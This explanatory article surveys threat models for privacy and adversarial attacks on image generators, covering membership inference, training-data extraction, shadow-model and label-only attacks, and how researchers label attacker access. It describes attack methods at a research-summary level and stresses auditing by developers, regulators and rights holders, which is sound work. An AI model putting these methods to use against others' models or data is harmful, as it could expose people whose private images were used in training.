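# Threat models for attacks on image generators: what an attacker can see, query and know

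## How image generators work and what attackers want from them

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture, usually guided by a text prompt. Its developers set its weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training it on a large collection of images. That collection may include medical scans, private photographs or artists' work, and traces of individual images can remain in the weights. Some attackers want to recover those traces, while others want to make the generator produce the wrong picture. A threat model states what an attacker wants, what access they have to the system, what they know beforehand and what resources they have. It also depends on the generator's design, because different designs compute different quantities that an attacker might measure.

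### How the main designs make an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers z, the latent code, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a real or generated image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. Training alternates between updating D to better separate real images from generated ones and updating G so that its images get higher values from D. After training, G makes an image in a single pass. D is no longer needed, so a company can deploy G without it.

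A variational autoencoder, or VAE, also has two networks, but they share one objective. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) trained the two networks jointly so that the rebuilt image resembles the original while the codes stay close to a standard normal distribution. Because of this closeness, anyone can generate a new image by drawing a code from the standard normal distribution and running the decoder on it.

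Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in small steps. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, each training step takes an image, mixes it with random noise and adjusts the network to predict that noise. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L(θ) = E[ ‖ ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t) ‖² ],  with  xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

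Here x₀ is the training image, ε is Gaussian noise of the same dimensions, and t is a step number drawn uniformly from 1 to T. The noised image is xₜ. The fixed number ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at t = T. The network ε_θ, with weights θ, estimates ε. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over all the values in the image, and E averages over images, steps and noise draws.

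The sampler starts with random noise, x_T. At each step from t = T down to t = 1, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts a share of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000, so each image required 1,000 evaluations of the network. Later samplers need far fewer, but an attacker's query count still differs greatly depending on whether it counts finished images or network evaluations.

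In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation diffusion needs by first training an autoencoder to compress images. They then add and remove noise on the compressed version and run the decoder once at the end.

Autoregressive image models work more like the language models behind chatbots. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a learned codebook. A transformer then predicts the tokens one at a time, each based on those before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Variants studied in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) include VAR, which predicts a whole grid of tokens at each step, from coarse to fine, and MAR, which samples its tokens from a small diffusion model.

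### How a prompt steers the picture

Rombach and colleagues also gave diffusion models a general way to take text. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network calculate how strongly each vector should influence each location in the image, and mix the vectors in accordingly. The loss has the same form as above, except that ε_θ also takes the encoded prompt as input. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, the text encoder is part of CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how CLIP encodes the prompt, the sampler draws a random latent, the network denoises it step by step with the encoded prompt as input, and the decoder produces the image.

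Most systems then strengthen the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with and without the condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. At each sampling step they compute both predictions and combine them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, c) − w · ε_θ(xₜ)

where c is the condition, such as a class label or an encoded prompt, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger w pushes the picture further towards the condition and makes the results less varied. The difference between the two predictions interests attackers too, since some membership attacks take their signal from it.

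Training often happens in two stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on a general collection of perhaps millions or billions of images. In fine-tuning, the developer or somebody else continues training on a much smaller set, such as one illustrator's drawings or one hospital's scans. Fine-tuning may repeat each of a few hundred images many times, which gives the model far more opportunity to memorise them than pre-training usually does. An attack that works on a fine-tuned model may therefore fail on the original pre-trained model.

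### What each model could report about a given image

A classifier outputs a probability for every label, and early membership attacks on classifiers used those probabilities. In *LOGAN* (2017), the first study of membership inference against generative models, Hayes, Melis and colleagues observed that a generator does not output label probabilities. It might still provide a measure of how probable a particular image is under the model, and an unusually high probability would suggest that the image was in the training data.

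A GAN cannot provide the probability density of an image, because it defines its distribution only through the samples it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues list this among the design's disadvantages. They estimated densities by placing a small Gaussian around each generated sample, but acknowledged that the method has high variance and works poorly in high dimensions. The discriminator's output cannot replace the density either. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns the density of real images divided by the sum of the real and generated densities, so if the generator matched the real distribution perfectly, D(x) would be ½ for every image.

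A VAE can report a lower bound. The exact probability of an image x requires a sum over every code that could have produced it, which is intractable, but Kingma and Welling show that

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The expectation measures how well the decoder rebuilds x from codes z sampled from the encoder. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from the normal distribution p(z).

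Diffusion models have a bound of the same kind. Ho and colleagues derived their loss from it by dropping the weights on the individual steps, and they could still calculate the bound for a trained model. When they trained a model with this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the bound averaged 3.75 bits per colour value on test images and 3.72 on training images, a gap of under 1%. Individual images may stand out much more, but the small average gap suggests how weak the evidence that an image was in the training set can be.

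Autoregressive models report the most. They assign a probability to each token given the earlier ones, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood of the whole sequence, with no bound involved. (It is a likelihood of tokens, not of pixels, and MAR's diffusion module makes it an exception.)

An ordinary user types a prompt and receives a picture, but doesn't see any of these numbers. To compute them, an attacker needs the model's weights or an operator willing to expose its internal predictions. What an attacker can do without the numbers depends on their level of access.

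### What attackers want

Membership inference means deciding whether a given picture, the candidate image, was in a model's training data. It does harm when being in that data is itself sensitive. If a model was trained on records of patients with one disease, showing that a person's record was among them suggests that the person has the disease. Hu, Salcic and colleagues give this example in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) and note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regards such an inference as a violation of confidentiality. Another example, from Hayes and colleagues, is a face generator trained on a database of criminals.

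Many people with reason to run a membership inference test are not attackers in the ordinary sense. Hayes and colleagues suggest that regulators could use it to support a suspicion that a company trained on personal data without a legal basis, and cite DeepMind's use of patient records from Britain's National Health Service for purposes beyond direct care. Companies can test their own models before giving outsiders access. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) call membership inference by far the most common technique for auditing machine-learning models. Artists and other rights holders have a similar use for it, and *ICAS* (2025) presents membership inference on diffusion models as a way to detect unauthorised training.

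An artist often has a whole portfolio to test, which a snooper lacks. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many images to test whether the model trained on the set. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed as few as 4 images for this with autoregressive models, compared with at least 200 with diffusion models. But the test also needs images that come from the same distribution and are known to be outside the training data. An illustrator who publishes everything online may have trouble finding such images.

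Training-data extraction is a more ambitious goal, in which the attacker makes the model output a near-copy of a training image they need not already possess. Kowalczuk and colleagues count an image as memorised when the distance between it and a generated image falls below a fixed threshold, so the count depends on both the distance measure and the threshold. Someone seeking private photographs would want extraction. So would a rights holder preparing a lawsuit, because a visible copy is easier to explain to a court than a statistical score. Carlini and colleagues note that extraction attacks build on membership inference, which separates real training examples from other outputs. The attacker may still need part of the image, though. Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 698 training images from one autoregressive model, but they started the model off with part of each tokenised image.

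Other attackers want wrong outputs rather than training data. They alter the prompt, perhaps by a few characters, so that the picture no longer shows what the prompt describes. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which aims to get unsafe content past a safety checker. The motive is less obvious than with stolen data, since people who corrupt their own prompts mostly harm themselves. The threat is more plausible when an attacker can tamper with text that someone else will submit, or wants to embarrass a service in public. Developers have the clearest motive, since they want to find out how fragile their model is before customers do.

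### How to tell whether a membership attack works

A membership attack scores each candidate image, and the attacker labels every image above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labelled as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labelled as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

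For example, two attacks might rank the same ten images, five members (M) and five non-members (N), differently. The images form 25 pairs of one member and one non-member, and an attack's AUC is the share of those pairs in which it ranks the member higher.

| Attack | Ranking, highest score first | AUC | Members caught with no false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N M M M M M N N N N | 20/25 = 0.80 | 0 of 5 |
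| B | M M N N N M N M N M | 13/25 = 0.52 | 2 of 5 |

Attack A has a clearly higher AUC than attack B, whose AUC is close to that of guessing. But attack A ranks a non-member highest, so it identifies no members if the attacker tolerates no false accusations, while attack B identifies two. The same can happen with larger samples. Suppose an attack scores 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and ranks 20 of the non-members above every member and the other 980 below. Its AUC is 0.98. At an FPR of 1%, which allows ten false accusations, its TPR is zero because the ten highest scores all belong to non-members.

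Carlini and colleagues found a real case of this in an image classifier. A simple attack that labels low-loss images as members was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. Nearly all its success came from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, and some recent work does so. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats that figure as a main metric and the AUC as supplementary.

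Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when members are rare. At that rate, Kowalczuk and colleagues report a true positive rate of 94.57% for their best result on autoregressive models and 6.38% for comparable attacks on diffusion models. If an investigator has 10,000 pictures, 100 of which were in the training data, either attack would wrongly flag about 99 pictures. The attack on autoregressive models would correctly identify about 95 members, so roughly half of the pictures it flagged would be false positives. The attack on diffusion models would correctly identify about six.

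The low figure for diffusion models depends on how good existing attacks are, as well as on the models themselves. Before Kowalczuk and colleagues designed an attack for autoregressive image models, the best method they borrowed from language models reached only 16.68%.

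## How an attacker's access and knowledge are specified

Success rates like these depend on what the researchers let the attacker see, do and know. Researchers can state those conditions precisely as a game between the attacker and a challenger who knows the right answer. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) defines such a game for diffusion models, and it fits other image generators with little change.

### Membership inference as a game

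1. The challenger draws a training set D from some distribution of images and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick the candidate image x from D. On tails, they draw a fresh x from the same distribution and make sure it isn't in D.
3. The challenger hands x to the attacker and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The attacker makes q queries to the model, and may also draw other images from the distribution. They then guess how the coin landed.
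5. The attacker wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time. Each assumption in a threat model changes one of these steps.

Do and Alabi's attacker takes no part in step 1, the training, and never sees D. Hayes and colleagues also gave their attackers the number of images in D, even when those attackers had no access to the weights. That number would help someone whose large pool of pictures includes the whole training set, since they could rank the pool and label exactly that many as members. An artist checking one drawing against a commercial model would gain little from the number and probably wouldn't know it. In *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026), D is a fine-tuning set, and the attacker has a copy of the pre-trained model that the developer started from.

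Step 2 assumes that a picture is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, and that both kinds come from the same distribution. For the investigator with 100 members among 10,000 pictures, the chance that a given picture is a member is only 1 in 100. The second assumption is easier to break by accident. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes an attack by Wu and others that used faces from LAION-Face as members and faces from two other collections as non-members. The best version correctly identified over 97% of the non-members. An attack could reach such a figure partly by telling the collections apart, which reveals nothing about the training.

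For text-to-image models, it matters whether the challenger hands over a caption with the image in step 3, because developers train these models on captioned pictures. Lian and colleagues assume that every image in the attacker's dataset has a caption. Wu and others instead have the attacker generate a substitute caption with an image-captioning tool. Their setup seems closer to the position of most rights holders, who know their own picture but may not know what text a web scraper stored with it.

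Step 4 holds most of the differences between threat models: what the attacker may send, what comes back, how often they may ask, and what other images they have. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, capture the first two in their notation. They write an attack as

A(x, M(θ)) → {0, 1}

where θ stands for the model's weights, an output of 1 means "member", and M is the "model publishing mechanism", the form in which the owner makes the model available. If the owner releases the weights, M changes nothing and the attacker receives θ itself. If the owner only lets people generate images, M is the generating function. The best possible attacker would answer 1 when

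log [ P(x ∈ D | x, θ) / P(x ∉ D | x, θ) ] ≥ 0

that is, when membership is at least as likely as not. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large generator, so practical attacks approximate them, and M determines what the attacker has to work with.

In step 4, Do and Alabi's formal game lets the attacker draw other images from the distribution but not from D. Their description of the attacker, however, also allows calibration data for setting thresholds, which "may contain labeled examples of known members". Known members can only come from D, so this attacker has more than the formal game allows. Do and Alabi call this allowance standard in the field, and it may well be, but an outsider testing a company's model would first have to find some known members.

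Step 5 treats a false accusation and a missed member as equally bad, unlike the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

The game covers only membership inference. Training-data extraction doesn't require the attacker to have x, so step 3, which hands x over, does not apply. Attacks that alter prompts to produce wrong images don't involve guessing the result of a coin flip.

### Four levels of access to a GAN

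Chen and colleagues sorted attackers on GANs by whether they could reach the latent code, the generator and the discriminator. This gave four levels.

At the lowest level of access, called full black-box, a passive attacker receives a set of generated images and cannot choose any input. A company that publishes a batch of synthetic medical scans but keeps the generator private would face this attacker.

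One level up, in the partial black-box setting, the attacker also has the latent code behind each image. Chen and colleagues consider this practical because some developers keep their model private but let users adjust the code, for instance to edit a face. An attacker who only sees which code produced which image, however, cannot control the next image. Chen and colleagues' attack at this level requires the attacker to choose codes freely, because it searches for the code whose image comes closest to the candidate. A seed gives less control, since it lets a user repeat an image or try many random ones but not set individual noise values.

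At the third level, the attacker has the generator's weights. Researchers commonly publish these so that others can check their results. Some organisations also release a generator in place of private data they cannot share. They first train it with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Chen and colleagues suggest that their white-box attack could measure how much risk remains in such a release.

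An attacker with the most access has the discriminator as well as the generator. This case is the easiest for the attacker because the discriminator is a classifier trained on the members, so older attacks on classifiers also work on it. It is also rare. Chen and colleagues think an attacker would get the discriminator only if the developers published the whole GAN with its source code for others to fine-tune. They criticize Hayes and colleagues for overlooking the more realistic case in which only the generator is public.

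The four levels suited GANs in 2020. A diffusion model's initial noise corresponds to the latent code, but the scheme does not cover a prompt, an uploaded picture or the predictions the model makes between the initial noise and the finished image. Diffusion models also normally have no discriminator.

### White, gray and black boxes for diffusion models

Researchers who attack diffusion models mostly describe the attacker as black-box, gray-box or white-box. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) gives typical definitions of these terms. A black-box attacker can send queries and see the generated pictures. A gray-box attacker also sees the added noise and the intermediate outputs at each step, but not the weights or gradients. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the source code.

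Do and Alabi define a gray-box query as a pair (g, t), where g is a noised image the attacker chooses and t is a step number. The attacker receives the network's noise prediction ε_θ(g, t). Sending the candidate image with t = 10 uses one query and returns one vector the same size as the image. If the attacker mixes the candidate with ten different draws of noise and sends all ten versions, that uses ten queries.

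With this access, the attacker can compute the training loss ‖ε − ε_θ‖² for any image, because they chose the noise ε and can subtract the model's prediction ε_θ from it. They can also generate images by running the sampler, with one query per denoising step. For a latent diffusion model, they would also need the autoencoder, so *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) lets the attacker compress the candidate image with the public encoder.

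It is unclear who could query the denoiser directly without also having its weights. Do and Alabi describe a hosted API, a service that other programs call over the internet, which accepts a noised image and a step number, but they name no such API in their threat model. Lian and colleagues call control over the denoiser unrealistic, because real systems typically offer only generation from start to finish. Rao and colleagues concede that their attack does not directly apply to an API that hides the denoiser's outputs and gives no control over the step. They consider the attack realistic for models such as Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser anyone can download.

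But someone who has downloaded the denoiser has the weights. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls the gray-box distinction "often methodological" and says such attacks generally assume local access to the model. People who use these attacks skip the gradients because they take much more computation. In many experiments, then, "gray-box" describes a way to save computation more than a limit on the attacker's access. The label would describe a real restriction if a company let an outside auditor query its denoiser without handing over the weights.

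The black-box label is just as loose. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) allows only text prompts, though the attacker may choose each one after seeing earlier pictures. Truong and colleagues also classify an attack by Li and others as black-box. It uploads the candidate image to an image-variation function, averages the variations and compares the average with the original. That attack and the one by Wu and others also need some of the model's real training images. Truong and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic in most situations, but it doesn't affect the label.

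### What NIST separates

The most general scheme is in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). It treats what attackers can do separately from what they know. It lists four capabilities for generative models and six for models that predict labels. The six are control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, limits on control over labels, and query access.

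Query access is the capability in step 4 of the game. NIST notes that it varies with how much control users have over generation and how much the service returns. Its examples come from language models, where a service might let users change the randomness of the output or see the probability of each word. The counterparts for an image generator would be letting users choose the seed or guidance setting, or see a noise prediction.

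Control over training data would change step 1, because the attacker would supply part of D. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to supply part of it by buying some of the listed domains and replacing their content.

Model control means being able to alter the weights, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available. Altering a downloaded generator doesn't affect anyone else's copy. Resource control means being able to tamper with documents or web pages that the system reads while it runs. It matters for attacks on outputs, where the victim may be someone whose prompt includes text from elsewhere.

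NIST treats attacker knowledge as a separate scale, running from white-box to black-box. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, "including the training data". This definition was written for predictive models, but NIST also refers to it for generative ones. Taken literally, it makes white-box membership inference pointless, because the attacker could look up whether an image was in the training data. One of NIST's examples of a gray-box attacker is someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. In most papers on diffusion models, that attacker would count as white-box.

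### The same label for different attackers

NIST's usage is one of several that conflict. Rao and colleagues use "gray-box" somewhat inconsistently. In reviewing earlier work, they say that gray-box attackers in general have access to weights, internal representations or both, but they define their own gray-box attacker as having no access to weights, gradients or internal activations. They also classify the loss-based attacks by Matsumoto and others and by Carlini and others (2023) as gray-box, while Truong and colleagues classify both as white-box because the attacks use the model's internal values.

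An attacker who can query the noise prediction can compute the loss with a subtraction and a sum, so the choice by Truong and colleagues doesn't describe access accurately. They have a reason for it, since a loss does look more internal than a prediction. But they classify another attack, CLiD, as gray-box even though it compares the model's loss with and without a caption.

For GANs and VAEs, labels such as "black-box" also cover what the attacker knows about the data. In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025), a partial black-box attacker may know some latent codes or have some of the real training images. These advantages are very different. A patient might have their own scans from a hospital but no control over the hospital's generator, while a programmer might control every latent code without having any training images.

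The table sets five threat models side by side.

| Threat model | Its label | Attacker sends | Attacker receives | Attacker also has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Black-box | Requests for images | Finished images | The size of the training set |
| *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* | Black-box | Prompts | Finished images | No training data and no details of the training |
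| Lian and colleagues | End-to-end | Prompts and initial noise | Finished images | The pre-trained base model, and a pool of images of unknown membership |
| Do and Alabi | Gray-box | A noised image and a step number | A noise prediction | Calibration images, possibly including known members |
| NIST, one example | Gray-box | Anything | Anything the weights can compute | No training data |

Lian and colleagues offer a partial alternative to the usual white-, gray- and black-box labels. They compare ten attacks, including their own, by whether each requires the weights, control of intermediate inputs, shadow models, knowledge of the base model, a trained classifier or auxiliary data. Only one attack needs the weights, but all of them need auxiliary data, which the usual labels don't cover.

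### What a download or a service would have to provide

Listing capabilities separately makes it easier to compare a threat model with a real product. The left column below describes someone who has downloaded a model. The right column lists what a hosted API or consumer app would have to offer to give its users the same capability.

| Capability | With downloaded weights | Through an API or app |
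|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any text, straight to the model | A text field, with no rewriting on the way to the model |
| Seed | Any | A setting for the seed |
| Initial noise | Any values | An input for the noise itself |
| Input image | Any, if the model can start from one | An image-to-image or variation function |
| Intermediate predictions | Every step | A function that takes a noised image and a step number and returns the predicted noise |
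| Weights | Yes | No; the provider would have to release them |
| Discriminator | Only for a GAN whose developers released it | Access to its scores, again only for a GAN |
| Auxiliary data | Not supplied by the weights | Not supplied by generation alone |
| Budget | The attacker's own computing power | Whatever prices, rate limits and monitoring allow |

The right-hand column lists conditions because services differ and their operators can change them at any time. Only the provider's documentation for a given service and date can show whether each condition holds. Researchers often generalise instead. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, for instance, states that commercial text-to-image APIs permit only input and output. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but "input" might mean a prompt alone or a prompt with a seed and a picture,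 which support different attacks. An app may also hide settings that the same company's API offers.

A threat model in which the attacker controls the initial noise but lacks the weights matters only if somebody hosts a model and lets users supply the noise. Lian and colleagues point out that the generation pipelines in diffusers, a software library for running diffusion models, accept initial noise as an input. But a person who runs such a pipeline on their own computer also has the weights, and doesn't need an attack that works without them. A host might have a reason to accept noise from users, since Lian and colleagues also cite image-editing methods that rely on changing it. Letting users set the seed would not be enough, because their attack starts from noise that the attacker has computed from the candidate image.

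There is even less evidence that outsiders can get noise predictions. Do and Alabi describe an interface that would return them, but Rao and colleagues treat such access as absent from ordinary APIs, as do Lian and colleagues. Until someone identifies a public service that returns them, the sensible reading is that DIME applies to downloadable models and to audits in which the operator cooperates. It is still useful in those settings. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge, and Rao and colleagues present their own attack chiefly as a way for developers to audit their models.

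Both columns can apply to the same attacker. Suppose a studio downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on an illustrator's drawings and offers the result through a website. The illustrator cannot access the fine-tuned weights but can download the original model. Lian and colleagues assume this combination. It seems among the more believable of the stronger threat models, provided that the studio says which model it started from and the website lets users choose the noise.

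### What a query costs

Do and Alabi count each evaluation of the denoising network as one query. They report that two queries per candidate can be enough, and that in some settings this beats earlier attacks that use 30. An illustrator testing 200 drawings would need 400 queries instead of 6,000. They argue that the saving matters when a service charges per query or limits the number of queries, which is true if the service sells noise predictions.

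Truong and colleagues describe how Matsumoto and others applied the passive attack from GAN-Leaks to a diffusion model by generating 12,000 images and finding the one nearest the candidate. With the original 1,000-step sampler, that would take 12 million network evaluations. Faster samplers greatly reduce that number, but an outside attacker still has to obtain 12,000 images, and most users of a hosted generator would pay for finished images. But the images don't depend on the candidate, so the attacker can reuse them to test any number of candidates. An attacker who writes new prompts for each candidate has to pay for new images each time.

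Some attacks do most of their computation before they query the target. Carlini and others trained 16 diffusion models on CIFAR-10 as shadow models for their 2023 attack, which identified over 70% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. A university group can train 16 generators of small photographs, but Truong and colleagues note that the same approach becomes extremely compute-intensive for large diffusion models, even if the attacker then needs few queries.

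## What changes when the model returns no confidence score

Shadow models like those Carlini and others trained come from earlier attacks on classifiers, which are easier targets. Attackers first used a classifier's label probabilities, or confidence scores, to find out whether an image was in the training data and to alter an image until the classifier mislabeled it. Later attacks did both using only the final label. An attacker who sees only a generator's pictures has to compute a score from them.

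### Attacks that read the score

A classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a training photograph and 0.80 for a similar new one. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second classifier to recognise such differences. Their attacker works as follows:

1. Collect data that resembles the target's training data, and split it several times into a training half and a held-out half.
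2. Train a shadow model on each training half, with the same algorithm or cloud service that produced the target.
3. Send both halves to the shadow model. Mark its probabilities for the training half "in" and those for the held-out half "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell "in" from "out".
5. Send the candidate to the target, and give the attack model the probabilities that come back.

The attack queries the target only in its last step, with a single query. Shokri and colleagues tested it on classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on shopping records. In the median class, 94% of the records it flagged on Google's model were members, and the figure for Amazon's model with default settings was 74%. Guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the figure was as high as 97%, but that classifier was badly overfitted, which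 makes members easy to spot. It labelled only 20% of new images correctly.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a much simpler attack that uses a single threshold and came close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack. Hu and colleagues list several quantities an attacker could threshold, including the loss, the highest probability and the entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. Entropy alone can mislead. Zero entropy suggests a member, but a classifier also produces it when it puts all its probability on a wrong label, which rarely happens with members.

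An attacker can also use scores to guide a search. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives perhaps the simplest example. To make a classifier mislabel an image, the attacker slightly raises one colour value of one random pixel and queries the classifier again. If the probability of the correct label falls, they keep the change. If it doesn't, they try lowering the value, then move on to another pixel. They stop when a different label has the highest probability.

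On ImageNet photographs, this attack took 1,665 queries on average and succeeded for 98.6% of the images. It can work even when each change has little effect, because the score is precise enough to show whether the change helped.

### Attacks that see only the label

A service can withhold the scores and return only the top label. Almost any small change leaves that label the same, so the pixel-by-pixel search gets no information about which changes help. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoids this problem with the boundary attack, which starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise. The attack first takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original photograph the same. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the photograph. It rejects any step that restores the correct label.

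The attack also adjusts the length of its steps. Close to the boundary between two labels, about half of the sideways steps should still produce the wrong label if the boundary is roughly flat over the length of a step. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The final image looks almost identical to the photograph but still gets the wrong label. Brendel and colleagues found that the changes were about as small as those from attacks that use the classifier's gradients.

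Attacking a model without confidence scores takes a large number of queries. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, the boundary attack averaged 123,407 queries, about 74 times as many as the search that used scores. Later label-only attacks, such as *ADBA* (2024), are designed to reduce that number.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many queries an attacker needs to get one particular wrong label under each restriction. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all the probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. At the price the paper quotes for one commercial classifier, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image.

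In one label-only attack, the attacker makes 50 copies of an image, adds a little random noise to each, and checks how the classifier ranks the target label. The average result rises as the image moves deeper into the target class, so the attacker can use it in place of the missing confidence score.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, applied a similar idea to training data. They measure how much change an image's label survives, and call the image a member if it survives a lot. The reasoning is exact for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels that computes its confidence as h(x) = σ(w·x + b). Here w and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The distance from x to the boundary is

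dist(x) = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(h(x)) / ‖w‖

so anyone who can measure the distance has the same information as the confidence score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for deep networks. They estimated the distance with an improved relative of the boundary attack, and also tried counting how often the label survives random noise.

With about 2,500 queries per image, the distance attack matched the best attack that used confidence scores. On CIFAR-100 it was right 88.0% of the time, against 88.1% with scores. Both numbers look less impressive beside the simplest baseline, which calls every correctly labelled image a member and every mislabelled one a non-member. Its accuracy is

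½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

and here it reached 83.5%. That implies a classifier 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. The thousands of extra queries therefore added 4.5 points to what one query had already given. *OSLO* (2024) also notes that label-only attacks struggle to reach a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

Still, the results suggest that hiding or blurring a classifier's scores is a weak defence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested MemGuard, which alters the scores but leaves the top label alone. On a classifier of people's location histories, MemGuard cut the accuracy of the score-based attack from 92.6% to 50%, no better than random guessing. The label-only attack stayed at 89.2%.

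### Why these methods fail on a generator

It would be tempting to conclude that hiding scores doesn't protect generators either. But label-only attacks rely on things that a generator lacks.

Unlike a classifier, an image generator doesn't return a prediction about the image the attacker is testing. A text-to-image system doesn't take that image as input at all. If a service accepts an uploaded image and returns variations of it, the attacker still has to work out what the variations imply about the original.

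Without labels there is also no decision boundary. An attacker could create one by running their own classifier on the generated pictures. The boundary attack works with any yes-or-no criterion, but it also needs steps that can be made as small as necessary. A prompt changes by at least one character, so there is no halfway point between "cat" and "car". An attacker who controls the initial noise can take smaller steps, but the boundary they find is where their own classifier switches labels, and distance from it has no clear connection with the training data.

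The same prompt also gives a different picture each time, unless the attacker can fix the seed. Brendel and colleagues mention randomness as a simple defence for classifiers, because it disrupts attacks that compare scores before and after a tiny change. They expected label-only attacks to cope better, but they were discussing classifiers, and a slightly random classifier still returns the same label for most images. Image generators are random without anyone adding randomness as a defence, and two pictures from one prompt may share little beyond their subject.

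A prompt has many acceptable answers. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a user can try 10 to 50 seeds with Imagen, Google's generator, and 50 to 200 with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 before new pictures look too much like earlier ones. Even if a drawing of a red bicycle was in the training data, a good generator asked for a red bicycle should usually produce a different one. Failure to reproduce a candidate image is therefore barely evidence that it wasn't in the training data, whereas a classifier's mislabelling of an image is at least weak evidence of that.

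### Building a score from pictures

The attacker therefore has to estimate a score, as Ilyas and colleagues did with noisy copies, but with less information. The estimate takes five steps, each of which introduces its own error.

| Step | What the attacker decides | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an input | Which prompt, picture or noise to send | The input may not call up the candidate even if the model has memorised it |
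| Collect images | How many to request, and with which settings | A small sample may be unrepresentative by chance |
| Compare | How to measure likeness | The measure may reward the wrong kind of likeness |
| Combine | Whether to use the mean, the maximum or something between | A mean hides rare copies, and a maximum depends heavily on luck |
| Calibrate | Which score counts as high | The images used to set the threshold may differ from the candidate, or be too few |

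Generating more pictures reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen prompt or a poor measure of likeness, so an attacker can get a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

If attackers have only a fixed batch of pictures, they cannot choose the input and usually look for the picture nearest to the candidate. An attacker who can write prompts may instead test whether the results stay close to the candidate as the wording changes. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* uses this approach.

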